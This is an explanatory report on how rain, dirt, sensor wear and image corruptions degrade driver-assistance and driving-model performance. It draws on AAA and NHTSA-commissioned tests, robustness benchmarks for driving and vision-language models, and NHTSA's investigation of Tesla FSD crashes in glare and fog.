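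AAA reported collisions in 17% of wet runs at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph. None of the dry runs at 25 mph ended in a collision, but 17% of those at 35 mph did. MotorBiscuit's *AAA Says Rain Hampers Driving Assistance Tech* wrongly reported that no car crashed in ideal conditions. The results for each car are more informative than the averages:

| Car | Dry, 25 mph | Wet, 25 mph | Dry, 35 mph | Wet, 35 mph |
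|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buick Enclave | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Hyundai Santa Fe | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Toyota RAV4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| All three | 0 of 12 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

The published collision rate of 17% for wet runs at 25 mph is consistent with two collisions in the 12 planned runs. The testers drove only ten of those runs, so the rate was 20%.

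The Toyota had five of the six wet collisions. The other two cars together had one collision in 16 wet runs and two in 16 dry ones, so the spray made no measurable difference for them. At 35 mph, the gap between four collisions in 12 and two in 12 could easily be chance, since a gap at least that large would arise nearly two times in three if water had no effect and the runs were independent. The evidence about the Toyota is much stronger. If water had no effect, all five of its collisions would fall on wet runs only about three times in a thousand. The test showed that rain on the glass can seriously impair one model, but it cannot establish how common the problem is.

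The Toyota's runs also suggest that it detected the dummy, since its collision warnings came at about the same distance in wet runs as in dry ones. In the worst run, at 35 mph, it began to brake 77 feet away, as it did on dry runs, but still hit the dummy at 22 mph. Its average braking force was only about 60% of the usual level, even though the road was dry. In one of the runs at 25 mph, it gave the warning on time but began braking at 24 feet instead of the usual 58. One plausible explanation is that the dry radar triggered the warning, but full braking also depended on the camera, whose blurred image delayed or interrupted it.

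Lane keeping did worse. At 45 mph, with the driver barely touching the wheel, the cars crossed a lane marker in 11 of 16 wet runs (69%). The Volkswagen left its lane in all four of its runs. The Buick weaved more widely and more often than on dry runs, while the Hyundai drifted left at first and then recovered. MotorBiscuit gives the failure rate in ideal conditions as 37%, which would be six of 16 runs. AAA's report gives no total for dry runs, but it does record that the Toyota left the road in one of its four. If 37% is right, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six, so most of the evidence that rain worsened lane keeping comes from the large changes in individual cars.

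Dirt had little effect. The testers used a six-inch stamp to apply a solution of dirt and insect particles to the glass in front of the camera. The cars avoided the dummy in all 24 braking runs, which was better than with a clean windscreen. The difference reflects how much results can vary over four runs rather than any benefit from the dirt. On the lane test, the Buick and the Toyota each left the lane once with a dirty windscreen. The stamp made one fixed pattern of spots, so a thicker layer might have had more effect.

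Some systems warn the driver or switch off when they can no longer work properly. None did so in the tests reported in AAA's *Rained Out*.

### What the spray left out

A car at 45 mph with a windscreen of ordinary size would collect about a litre of water a minute in rain of 20 mm an hour, including the extra drops it drives into. This rough estimate suggests that a litre a minute means heavy rain, about eight times the limit in the invented operational design domain (ODD) given earlier.

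Only the windscreen got wet, however. In a real storm, rain also fills the air between the car and the obstacle, and traffic throws up spray. Water covers the lane markings, reflects the sky or headlights, and can form a film over the radar. Cars also take longer to stop on wet roads. On dry asphalt at 35 mph, the Toyota stopped on average about seven inches from the dummy, so even with perfect detection it would have had almost no margin on a slippery road. The test therefore probably understated the effect of rain of that intensity. But a single nozzle close to the glass does not produce natural drops, and it may have blurred the camera's view more than real rain would.

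Outdoor rain rigs wet the road and the air as well as the car. Cameras, radars and lidars all perform worse under these rigs, but in different ways and to different degrees. Adding artificial rain to camera images is cheaper still, but it tests only the software that interprets the images. The cars in the spray test are also old. Emergency braking for pedestrians at night improved greatly between 2019 and 2025, and braking in rain may have improved too, so the collision rates from the spray test may not hold for a new car.

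### Imitating years of wear

Unlike rain, scratches and bad repairs stay with a car for years. The average car on US roads was 12.1 years old in 2021, while one supplier expected some of its long-range radars to last ten years. NHTSA commissioned the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute to study how ageing affects sensors. *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation* (Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The study excluded rain and lighting, which NHTSA is examining separately.

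The team found no established method for ageing a sensor artificially. It interviewed experts at four carmakers, four suppliers and a trade association, collected damaged parts from real vehicles, and then imitated the damage on removable plates. A plate could slide in front of one sensor after another, so each faced the same damage. After tests with many materials, the team kept the ones whose effects were both large and distinct, and made each at several severities. These are some of them:

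| Material on the plate | Damage it imitates | Low, medium and high severity |
|---|---|---|
| Sandblasted acrylic | Pitting and scratches | 1, 5 and 10 passes |
| Clear sealant | Tree sap | 0.5, 1 and 2 mm thick |
| Grey tint | Discoloured plastic or glass | Lets through 35%, 20% and 5% of light |
| Shellac | A hardened, distorting film | 3, 6 and 12 coats |
| Blacktop | Road tar | 3, 5 and 6 mm thick |
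| Body filler over metal mesh | A poor bumper repair | Filler below, level with and above the mesh |

The first four went in front of cameras and lidars, and the last two in front of radars. Other plates carried epoxy, spruce needles or the film that plastics give off as they age.

For the component tests, the researchers mounted cameras, radars and lidars on the roof of a Chevrolet Impala and used an identical Impala as the target. In one manoeuvre, the test car closed in on the moving target and then fell back, which varied the distance. In another, it weaved towards the parked target at 15 or 35 mph, which varied the angle. Satellite positioning in both cars gave the true distance to within about 10 cm.

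Lidar showed the clearest losses. At about 13 metres, the most expensive model normally received 2,050 points from the target, but behind the most heavily sandblasted plate it received 62, a loss of 97%. A cheaper solid-state lidar lost nearly half its points at 20 metres behind even the most lightly sandblasted plate. The camera lost little or none of its maximum range behind most plates, but in three of the four manoeuvres, as few as three coats of shellac stopped it from identifying the target at all.

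Filler over mesh was one of the most disruptive radar plates. Radio waves do not easily pass through holes smaller than their wavelength. The mesh had holes of 3 to 4 mm, so it blocked the 12.5 mm waves of a 24 GHz radar more than the 3.9 mm waves of a 77 GHz one. A bumper that a body shop repaired this way could look smooth and freshly painted but partly block the radar behind it.

Some sensors struggled even without damage, so the comparisons need some care. One long-range radar never tracked the parked car during the 35 mph weaving test, with or without a plate, so that test can't be used to measure how damage affects that radar.

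The tests were also easier than real traffic in two ways. The researchers used satellite positions to pick out which lidar and radar points belonged to the target, which a car on the road cannot do. They also used only cars as targets in the later trials, because a pedestrian in early trials gave very weak lidar echoes. The study therefore provides little evidence about pedestrians, who face the most harm if a worn sensor misses them.

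### Why more damage did not always mean more error

In the measurements, a thicker layer of dirt did not always do more harm. At 13 metres, the solid-state lidar received 495 points from the target without a plate, and 428, 454 and 303 behind thin, medium and thick sealant. Sealant both blocks and bends light, and a curved patch can act as a weak lens, so the result depends on the patch's shape as well as its thickness.

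In the faster distance test, a 24 GHz radar surprisingly tracked the target more often behind the heaviest layer of filler and mesh than behind the two lighter ones. In the faster weaving test, its average position error also fell as the filler became more severe. Stowe and colleagues suggest that heavy damage may remove the weak echoes and leave only the strongest, which are the most likely to come from the target.

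Average position error can make a damaged radar look better than an intact one. Suppose a radar receives five echoes from a car, with position errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 1.5 and 2.1 metres, an average of 0.9 metres. If damage removes the two weakest echoes, and these are also the least accurate, the average falls to 0.3 metres. The radar looks three times as accurate, but it has lost two fifths of its data, and at a greater distance it might receive nothing at all. Because the average leaves out missed detections, test results for a damaged sensor have to include how often and how early it detected the target, as well as how accurately.

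In these tests, damage to the radars changed signal strength more than the measured position. A weaker signal may mean the system detects an obstacle later, which matters mostly at high speed. Suppose damage cuts the distance at which a system detects a stopped car from 120 metres to 40. At 20 mph, the car needs about 5 metres to stop under hard braking, so a test at that speed would show no difference. At 65 mph, it needs about 53 metres and would hit the stopped car at roughly 32 mph.

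### Three outcomes on production cars

The final tests used three production cars, each with a forward radar and a windscreen camera. The researchers put damaged plates over the radar to test collision warning and automatic emergency braking (AEB), and over the camera to test lane functions. In the braking tests, the cars approached a soft dummy car at the lowest speed at which AEB would work. Whether a type of damage made a difference depended on how the car processed the weakened signal and whether another sensor could compensate.

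Several manufacturers had told the researchers that a system would disable itself if a health check found that its performance had fallen. Limited tests supported this, particularly for collision warning and automatic emergency braking (AEB). One car's self-diagnostics reported a system error on the instrument panel.

*The feature kept working but got worse.* The lane tests recorded how much of the time each system was right or wrong about the lane lines and the warnings it should give. In one example, the system detected neither line and did not warn that the car was leaving its lane on the left. A driver who hears no warning cannot tell this failure from safe driving.

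Some systems that combined sensors worked as before even when one sensor had stopped working altogether, which is the benefit fusion is meant to provide. But the braking tests were run with only the radar covered and the camera clean, whereas rain, mud or a frontal collision may affect both. The low test speed would also have hidden a moderate loss of sensor range.

The Toyota's braking and the Volkswagen's lane keeping got much worse without any alert, while the Hyundai's braking hardly changed. The study tested three cars, so it shows that each of these outcomes can occur but not how often. The results do help explain the rain test.

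### Why silent degradation is the most dangerous

A feature that still works most of the time may seem better than one that has switched itself off. Whether it is depends on what the driver does. Consider a car with lane keeping on a winding road, and suppose that the driver is not watching the road in 10% of bends when the feature is on, but in only 1% when they know it is off. If the driver's lapses and the feature's failures are unrelated, the results are:

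| State of the feature | Bends the feature fails to handle | Bends the driver is not watching | Bends that nobody handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Silently degraded | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Off, and the driver knows | 100% | 1% | 1% |

The silently degraded feature still handles four bends in five, but neither it nor the driver handles the rest, which is twice as many bends as would go unhandled without the feature. On these assumptions, the feature becomes worse than having none once it fails in more than 10% of bends. The driver also has little reason to become more careful, because most bends still go well.

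The last row depends on the driver receiving and understanding the message. If the feature switched off and the driver didn't notice, 10% of bends would go unhandled, five times as many as with the degraded feature. A sudden shutdown mid-bend could be even worse. So a shutdown is safer only if the system gives a clear warning early enough for the driver to respond.

Drivers rely less on AEB, so the harm comes mainly from how long a silent fault lasts. Without a warning light to prompt a repair, an owner may drive without protection for years.

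Shutting down also has drawbacks. If engineers make the health check very sensitive, the feature will turn off in every rain shower, including many in which it would have prevented a crash, and drivers will learn to ignore the message. Some owners will also leave the warning light on because repairs are expensive. Stowe and colleagues quote 2018 figures of $900 to $1,300 for replacing a front radar and $850 to $1,900 for a front camera. A better design would respond in stages, for instance by lowering the maximum speed for hands-free driving when sensor range falls, and shutting down only if the sensors get worse.

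All of these responses require the system to detect the problem. A system can detect a blocked radar by comparing the distance at which it now picks up objects with the distance at which it usually does. This doesn't work on an empty road, where even an unblocked radar detects nothing. A system can also compare two sensors that cover the same area, but when their readings differ, it has to determine which is wrong.

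Misalignment is particularly hard to detect because the signal remains strong. The researchers moved a camera from one saloon car to another of similar size, which changed its angle by a few degrees and its height by a few centimetres. The camera still detected a parked car but misplaced it by several metres. A minor collision, a suspension repair or a new windscreen can misalign a sensor in the same way, sometimes without triggering a fault code. The interviews left it unclear whether repair shops and owners know that replacing a windscreen can affect the camera behind it.

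## Driving models trained mostly on clear scenes

Even with clean, well-aligned sensors, a system can fail because of the software that interprets their data. In modern systems, this software is largely a neural network trained on recorded driving, and most recordings show daylight and ordinary weather. When the car enters fog, a network trained on clear scenes receives data that differs from its training data, which is called a distribution shift.

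### Why training favours common conditions

During training, the network makes a prediction for each example, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong the prediction is. An algorithm then adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over all examples:

L = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

Here pᵢ is the share of the training data from condition i, and Lᵢ is the average loss in that condition. The formula matches the one for the overall failure rate, with shares of data in place of shares of miles. If fog makes up 1% of the data, reducing the fog loss by one unit lowers the average by only 0.01. The algorithm will give up that improvement if doing so reduces the clear-weather loss by slightly more than 0.01.

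Suppose training on a set of images that is 99% clear and 1% foggy could produce either of two pedestrian detectors. For simplicity, the loss is the share of pedestrians missed.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in clear weather | 2% | 3% |
| Missed in fog | 40% | 10% |
| Average | 2.38% | 3.07% |
| Worst condition | 40% | 10% |

Standard training selects detector A because its average loss is lower. Minimising the loss in the worst condition would instead select detector B. One way is to keep increasing the weight of whichever condition currently has the highest loss. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) applies the idea to neural networks, with the data divided into known groups.

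Out of a million pedestrians, detector B misses 3,000 fewer in fog but 9,900 more in clear weather. It is the better choice only if a miss in fog does more than 3.3 times as much harm as one in clear weather. Standard training would select detector B if each foggy image were counted four times.

With worst-condition training, a large network can also memorise a few hundred foggy images and still fail on new ones, so a low worst-condition loss in training may not carry over to the road. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* finds a large gap between performance on training data and on new data unless engineers use strong regularisation, which stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. If people labelled the foggy images carelessly, the loss on them stays high whatever the network learns, and training may overfit to the mistakes, as the textbook *Trustworthy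 Machine Learning* (2023) explains. Worst-condition training also does nothing for a condition missing from the data.

### From ImageNet-C to driving benchmarks

To measure how fog affects a model, testers need pairs of images that differ only in the fog, which are rare on real roads. In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich instead used software to corrupt ordinary photographs. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, has 15 main corruptions, including noise, blur, snow and fog, each at five severities. Other researchers soon applied the same corruptions to street scenes.

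Later driving benchmarks cover more types of corruption. nuScenes-C, based on recorded drives in the nuScenes dataset, has 27 corruptions at five severities. *GraphWorld* (2026) reports that on the benchmark's snow, rain and fog, the existing planner SparseDrive had average collision rates of 0.30% to 0.36%. The paper's own planner had rates of 0.16% to 0.17%, still twice its rate of 0.08% on clean images. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) adds matching corruptions to lidar data and garbles the model's text instructions. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) controls which part of the image is corrupted, since a blurred patch of sky matters much less than a blurred pedestrian.

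### DriveBench and answers without a picture

Vision-language models take in images and text and answer in words. Some developers hope to use them in cars because they can explain their decisions. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether these explanations depend on what the cameras show. Its benchmark, DriveBench, has 19,200 frames and 20,498 questions with answers. It covers perception (what nearby objects are doing), prediction (what they will do), planning (what the car should do) and behaviour (how the car itself will steer and change speed).

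The team tested 12 models on clean images and on 15 corruptions. These included darkness, fog, snow, rain, water on the lens, crashed cameras, lost frames and transmission errors. In a final test, the models received completely black images and had only the text of the question to go on. Another language model graded each answer out of 100 for correctness and for the quality of its explanation. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had these scores:

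| Task | Clean images | Average over 15 corruptions | Black images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 35.4 | 35.3 | 36.5 |
| Prediction | 51.3 | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Planning | 75.8 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| Behaviour | 45.4 | 44.3 | 50.0 |

GPT-4o scored about as well with no picture at all (last column), so the first two columns are not good evidence that it copes well with bad conditions. When people answered a sample of the multiple-choice questions, their scores fell with corrupted images, from 47.7 to 38.3 on perception and from 69.5 to 54.1 on behaviour. The corruptions had therefore removed information needed to answer the questions.

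On perception questions with three options, GPT-4o chose correctly 59.0% of the time with clean images and 59.5% with black ones, well above the 33% expected from guessing. The questions state which camera recorded an object and where it appears in the frame, and a model can often infer from this how the object is likely to be moving. On behaviour questions with four options, GPT-4o was right about 25% of the time with or without images, which is no better than chance, so corrupting the images could hardly have lowered its score.

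Some models did rely on the images. When the images were black, the perception accuracy of Qwen2-VL, a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, fell from 60.0% to 23.5%. Such a large fall is a good sign because it shows that the model was using the camera.

Xie and colleagues also named the corruption in the question, for instance by mentioning that it was snowing. GPT-4o's accuracy then fell by 8 points in snow, 9 in fog and 13 in darkness. Some models began to reply that the image was too poor to answer from. The scoring counts such replies as wrong, but a car needs to detect degraded images like this, without being prompted.

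*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang et al., 2026) tested newer models with more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions about camera, lidar and radar data from real rain, sleet, snow and fog. When visibility was poor, OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the suitably cautious action 92% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always did. But GPT-5 identified the risky object or area only 53% of the time, and Gemini 68%. GPT-5 correctly judged whether a proposed path was safe 54% of the time, and Gemini 72%. A model that always recommended caution would probably do well on the questions about what to do without understanding the scene. Gemini's scores may be inflated, because the team used it to refine the questions and labels before people checked them.

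### Clean scores and corrupted scores

Vision-language-action models produce a planned path as well as, or instead of, words, so testing them can show where a car would go, which a question-and-answer test does not. In *GWMDriveVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built common software for ten families of these models and corrupted the camera images in the same way for each. In their main test, the model plans the next four seconds of driving in each of 12,146 recorded scenes. A simulator scores each plan out of 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress and comfort. A plan that leaves the drivable area scores zero.

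The blur had a radius of 4 pixels, and the dimming halved the brightness. These are the scores for six of the models, where 2B and 8B stand for about two and eight billion parameters:

| Model | Clean | Blur | Dimmed | Rain | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 84.2 | 80.4 | 79.8 | 59.2 | 56.9 |
| WAM-Flow | 90.4 | 88.2 | 88.0 | 84.8 | 82.6 | 78.3 |
| ReCogDrive-2B | 90.7 | 87.3 | 90.2 | 88.6 | 88.2 | 84.9 |
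| ReCogDrive-8B | 90.9 | 89.2 | 90.4 | 89.1 | 88.7 | 85.1 |
| Qwen-Drive | 90.5 | 88.2 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| DriveBase+ | 91.3 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 89.2 | 89.3 | 86.0 |

Six of the 11 models in the comparison score within two points of each other on clean images, but their scores in snow span 32 points. Among all 11 models, 17 of the 55 possible pairs rank in the opposite order in snow, so a buyer who chose between two models by their clean scores would often pick the one that is worse in snow.

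Small losses also need careful interpretation. A fall of two points could mean that every plan got slightly worse, or that two plans in every hundred went from nearly perfect to leaving the road. A loss can also be small because the model makes little use of its cameras, which was the cause of GPT-4o's steady scores. Fu and colleagues replaced every camera image with plain grey to measure how much each model relied on its cameras. They found that one version of a model called NoRD, which barely suffered from several corruptions, made little use of its cameras and scored only 76.6 on clean images.

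### A closed-loop test on a real street

The tests so far are open-loop, meaning that the model's output does not affect which images it receives next, as it would in a closed-loop test. A car that heads one degree off course at 20 km/h drifts about 10 cm sideways every second. On the road, each new image then comes from a slightly worse position, which may be unlike anything in the training data. An open-loop test doesn't show this effect because the recorded images still come from the middle of the lane.

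In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) ran closed-loop tests with a Volkswagen Passat on a 450-metre public street. The street had three curves, no lane markings and parked cars that partly blocked the lane. A small neural network steered the car at 20 km/h using only camera images. The researchers corrupted the live images before they reached the network, starting at the highest of five severities and working down until the car completed the route. They had already measured how much each corruption changed the network's steering on recorded images.

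The offline errors predicted failures on the street only moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.56 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). None of the five worst cases offline was among the five worst on the street. Simulated raindrops, for example, caused more than three times the average offline error of a frosted-glass blur. Yet the car completed the route with the raindrops at full severity and oversteered with the blur at each of the three highest severities.

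The team also tested a separate lidar-based system, and its failures were even harder to predict. One type of noise around nearby vehicles left 94% of the usual detections intact, but every run ended in what the researchers classed as a collision. In real runs, the system briefly stopped detecting parked cars, which barely lowers a detection rate averaged over all frames.

Simulators allow closed-loop tests of more situations, including ones too dangerous to stage. *Fail2Drive* (2026) pairs each ordinary simulated route with a version in which the objects, road layout or behaviour of other traffic are unfamiliar. According to *ROSE-Drive* (2026), the model AutoMoT scored 97.6 out of 100 on held-out routes of an older benchmark, Bench2Drive, but 79.5 on held-out routes of Fail2Drive. The two sets of routes differ in other ways, so the gap only roughly measures the effect of unfamiliar conditions.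 AutoMoT scored 87.2 on a newer version of Bench2Drive, which suggests that a score near 100 may partly reflect an easy test.

### How much the remedies help

The easiest remedy is to train on artificially corrupted images. Fu and colleagues trained a planner on equal shares of clean, blurred and dimmed images, which cut its average loss under blur and dimming from 2.20 points to 0.38, with no loss on clean images. The training helped much less with other corruptions. In one training run, the loss under three of them fell by 0.61 points, but almost all of the improvement was under motion blur, which resembles the blur in the training images. After a further stage of training, the planner lost 2.41 points on average in fog, rain, snow and overexposure, compared with 2.61 for a version trained without corrupted images.

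That further stage was reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for plans that score well. It used only clean images and increased the planner's loss under blur and dimming by 0.46 points. Engineers who train a model to handle bad conditions therefore need to test it again after later training on clear scenes.

A wider range of corruptions seems to help much more. Lambertenghi and colleagues gave their steering network a corrupted copy of each training image, with the type and severity chosen at random from several dozen corruptions. They then had the retrained network and the original each drive the car three times in each of four conditions: real mud on the windscreen, raindrops, sun glare and a wet road. The retrained network completed all 12 runs, and the original completed one. In good conditions, both completed all three runs, but the retrained network kept closer to the intended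 path.

The difference is far too large to be chance, but the experiment was easy in some respects. The network only had to steer, and it was trained and tested on the same street, though in different seasons. The retrained network also had twice as many training images, so some of the improvement may come from the additional training rather than from the corruptions.

Engineers can also collect more data in real bad weather. Yan and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model first on questions about normal weather and then on questions about fog, snow, sleet and rain. These are its average scores on their benchmark:

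| Training | Judging what each sensor can detect | Locating objects | Making decisions about risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 43.7 | 48.9 | 67.5 |
| Normal weather | 55.0 | 79.8 | 84.9 |
| Normal, then bad weather | 65.3 | 83.9 | 86.4 |

Most of the improvement in the last two columns came before the model was trained on any bad weather, probably because it was learning how to answer this type of question. Bad-weather training helped most with judging what each sensor could detect, where accuracy in snow rose from 37% to 63%. This second stage also switched to reinforcement learning, so the bad-weather data may not explain the whole gain. On DriveBench's artificial rain, the fully trained model beat the original by only about one point.

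Adding other sensors helps some of these models but not others. On real night scenes, adding lidar raised the accuracy of the untrained version of the same model from 64% to 73%, and in rain from 56% to 63%. DriveLMM-o1, a specialist driving model, gained nothing from lidar in either condition. It was trained only on camera images, so it had not learned to use lidar data.

The last remedy is to let the model adapt during use. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adjusts about 0.1% of a model's parameters as it drives. Each adjustment takes about 20 milliseconds. The new images have no labels, so the method uses the model's confidence and the car's movement instead. It favours changes that make the model's perception more confident, but keeps a change only if it would have made the model's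 last prediction of the car's position more accurate.

Under severe corruption, this recovered on average 36% of the lost accuracy in predicted paths and 30% of the increase in collisions, but only 9% of the loss in a broader planning score. Confidence is also a risky target, because a model can become more confident in a wrong answer. The tests could not reveal a weakness in the comparison of positions, because they used recorded drives, in which the car followed a competent driver's path whatever the model predicted. When the model controls the car, its own decisions determine the actual path, so a car that drifts out of its lane as planned would seem to confirm the plan.

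Adapting a driving model to hard conditions can improve one measure while worsening another. In *RoCA* (2025), retraining a planner on labelled low-light images reduced its average path error from 0.577 to 0.547 metres but raised its collision rate from 0.145% to 0.228%. For motion blur, the same procedure cut the collision rate by two thirds.

### Does artificial weather predict real weather?

Most of these benchmarks use weather that software has added to clear images, so they may measure how well models handle image filters rather than real weather. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compares many models' scores on artificial corruptions with their scores on photographs of real fog, rain, snow and darkness. The models label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on, and all of them were trained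 on the same clear images from European cities.

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for. Scores on artificial snow account for about 75% of the differences between models in real snow, while scores on artificial fog account for only 12% of the differences in real fog. Surprisingly, scores on artificial frost predict performance in real fog better than scores on artificial fog do. The result for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption makes images lighter.

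Fog is hard to imitate because it hides distant objects more than near ones. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) explains that ImageNet-C's fog is an image filter with no information about distance, whereas physical simulations calculate fog from the depth and lighting of the scene. *FogDrive* (2026), a dataset of simulated fog at three densities, still advises users to confirm any result on real measurements. Generative video models can now add realistic bad weather to clear driving footage, as in *RealWeather* (2026), which may narrow the gap between simulated and real conditions.

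The sceptic is therefore right about fog and night but mostly wrong about snow and average robustness. Even a high correlation shows only that the same models tend to do well in both tests, not how much worse any of them will perform in real weather. A manufacturer can reasonably use artificial corruptions to compare designs early on, but needs to test in real fog and darkness before declaring either part of an operational design domain.

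Artificial weather can be useful for training even if it is a poor predictor of performance in real weather. The corruptions that helped the steering network handle real mud and glare were often crude, and some, such as dotted lines drawn across the image, look like nothing on a road. They may work because they stop the network from relying on fine details that any disturbance would destroy.

### Do larger models close the gap?

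Larger models trained on more data might learn to handle bad weather without special effort. Some evidence supports this. The larger ReCogDrive lost 1.1 points under blur and dimming, while the smaller one lost 1.9, though the two scored almost the same on clean images. On Yan and colleagues' benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored higher than the 8-billion-parameter version in all three areas, with 67 compared to 47 for locating objects.

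Other comparisons show little or no benefit from larger models. In artificial fog, rain, snow and overexposure, the larger ReCogDrive lost 2.5 points on average and the smaller one 2.7. InternVL3 did slightly worse with 38 billion parameters than with 8 billion in all three areas of Yan and colleagues' benchmark. These comparisons also provide little evidence about the effect of more data, because none of them varies the amount of training data while keeping the model the same.

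Design and training can matter far more than model size in hard conditions. AutoVLA's language model has 3.8 billion parameters and Qwen-Drive's has 4.5 billion, and their clean scores are within about a point of each other. In Fu and colleagues' four weather and lighting tests, Qwen-Drive lost 1 point on average and AutoVLA lost 19.

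## Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a Level 2 system that works on city streets as well as highways and relies entirely on cameras. When glare or fog impairs them, FSD has to detect the problem early enough for the driver to act. NHTSA has been investigating whether it does this since 2024.

### From a fatal crash to a 24-part request

In late November 2023, two vehicles collided on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona, and blocked the left lane. A Toyota 4Runner stopped, and two people got out to help direct traffic. Just after 5 pm, a Tesla Model Y hit the Toyota and one of the helpers, according to the police account published by KQED. The helper, 71-year-old Johna Story, died at the scene. Sun glare had caused the earlier collision, and the Tesla was using FSD, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD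 crash in Arizona*. Video from the Tesla shows direct sunlight obscuring the road, Carscoops reports. Police said the sun was in the driver's eyes and brought no charges, according to *NHTSA’s investigation into Tesla “full self-driving” has link to Arizona*.

Story's death was the first known pedestrian fatality linked to FSD. Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the case settled in 2026 on undisclosed terms.

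A standing NHTSA order requires carmakers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance. Tesla reported this crash on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened. The delay alone does not prove a breach, because the deadline runs from the day the company receives notice of a crash. But NHTSA opened an audit, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), of numerous Tesla reports that arrived several months or more after the crashes. Most of those reports were due within one or five days of notice.

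NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, of an estimated 2.4 million cars on 17 October 2024. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million cars, including newer model years. By then the agency had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and was about to examine six more incidents, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). An engineering analysis is the last step before NHTSA closes a case or presses for a recall, and it usually takes up to 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. On that schedule, this one would end by about September 2027.

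On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 sets of questions, with answers due on 12 August. Tesla asked for more time on eight of them, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for those to 23 September. The eight include the requests for crash records, tests of new camera software and the background to an internal document about radar.

Neither a reply from Tesla nor an outcome of the investigation had become public by early December. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026) still treated the investigation as open on 5 December, but this is weak evidence because AI wrote the article.

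Much of the evidence may never become public. One of Tesla's 2025 responses was entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Tesla later sought confidentiality for material on 22 crash reports (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025) and on eight more (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026).

### What NHTSA alleges

NHTSA narrowed its description of the problem as the case went on. In 2024, it was examining whether FSD's engineering controls failed "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility. The alleged defect is now that FSD's degradation detection system fails "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". Under this definition, sunlight blinding a camera would not be a defect in itself if the system detected the problem and warned the driver in time.

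NHTSA says that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The driver then had no warning that the system had stopped responding to traffic. Stowe and colleagues found the same silent degradation when they covered sensors with damaged plates.

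The investigation covers only some hard conditions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) defines reduced visibility as circumstances "that the vehicle cannot clear", such as airborne dust or a light source that stops the system from classifying objects. Ordinary rain and darkness may not qualify, because wipers and headlights can deal with them.

Even a correct alert can come too late for the driver to stop. At 65 mph, a car covers 29 metres a second and needs about 53 metres to stop under hard braking. If the alert comes two seconds before impact, the car is 58 metres from the obstacle, so the driver has less than 0.2 seconds to start braking, far less than anyone needs. NHTSA has therefore asked Tesla to break the delay into three parts: from when fog or glare comes into view until the system recognises it, from recognition to the alert, and from the alert until FSD disengages.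 Shortening only one of these may not give the driver enough time.

Tesla began work on an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the Arizona crash. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed, but not that it would have prevented them. NHTSA does not explain why the analysis excluded the other six. An update that might have changed only a third of the known cases is a weak remedy. NHTSA is concerned about both the original detector and the updated version. In March 2026, it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

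Nine crashes is also likely an undercount. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD engaged, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Nine is a small number among 3.2 million cars, but judging the risk in glare or fog would also require knowing how far the cars drove in those conditions with FSD on.

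### Degradation detection as a classifier

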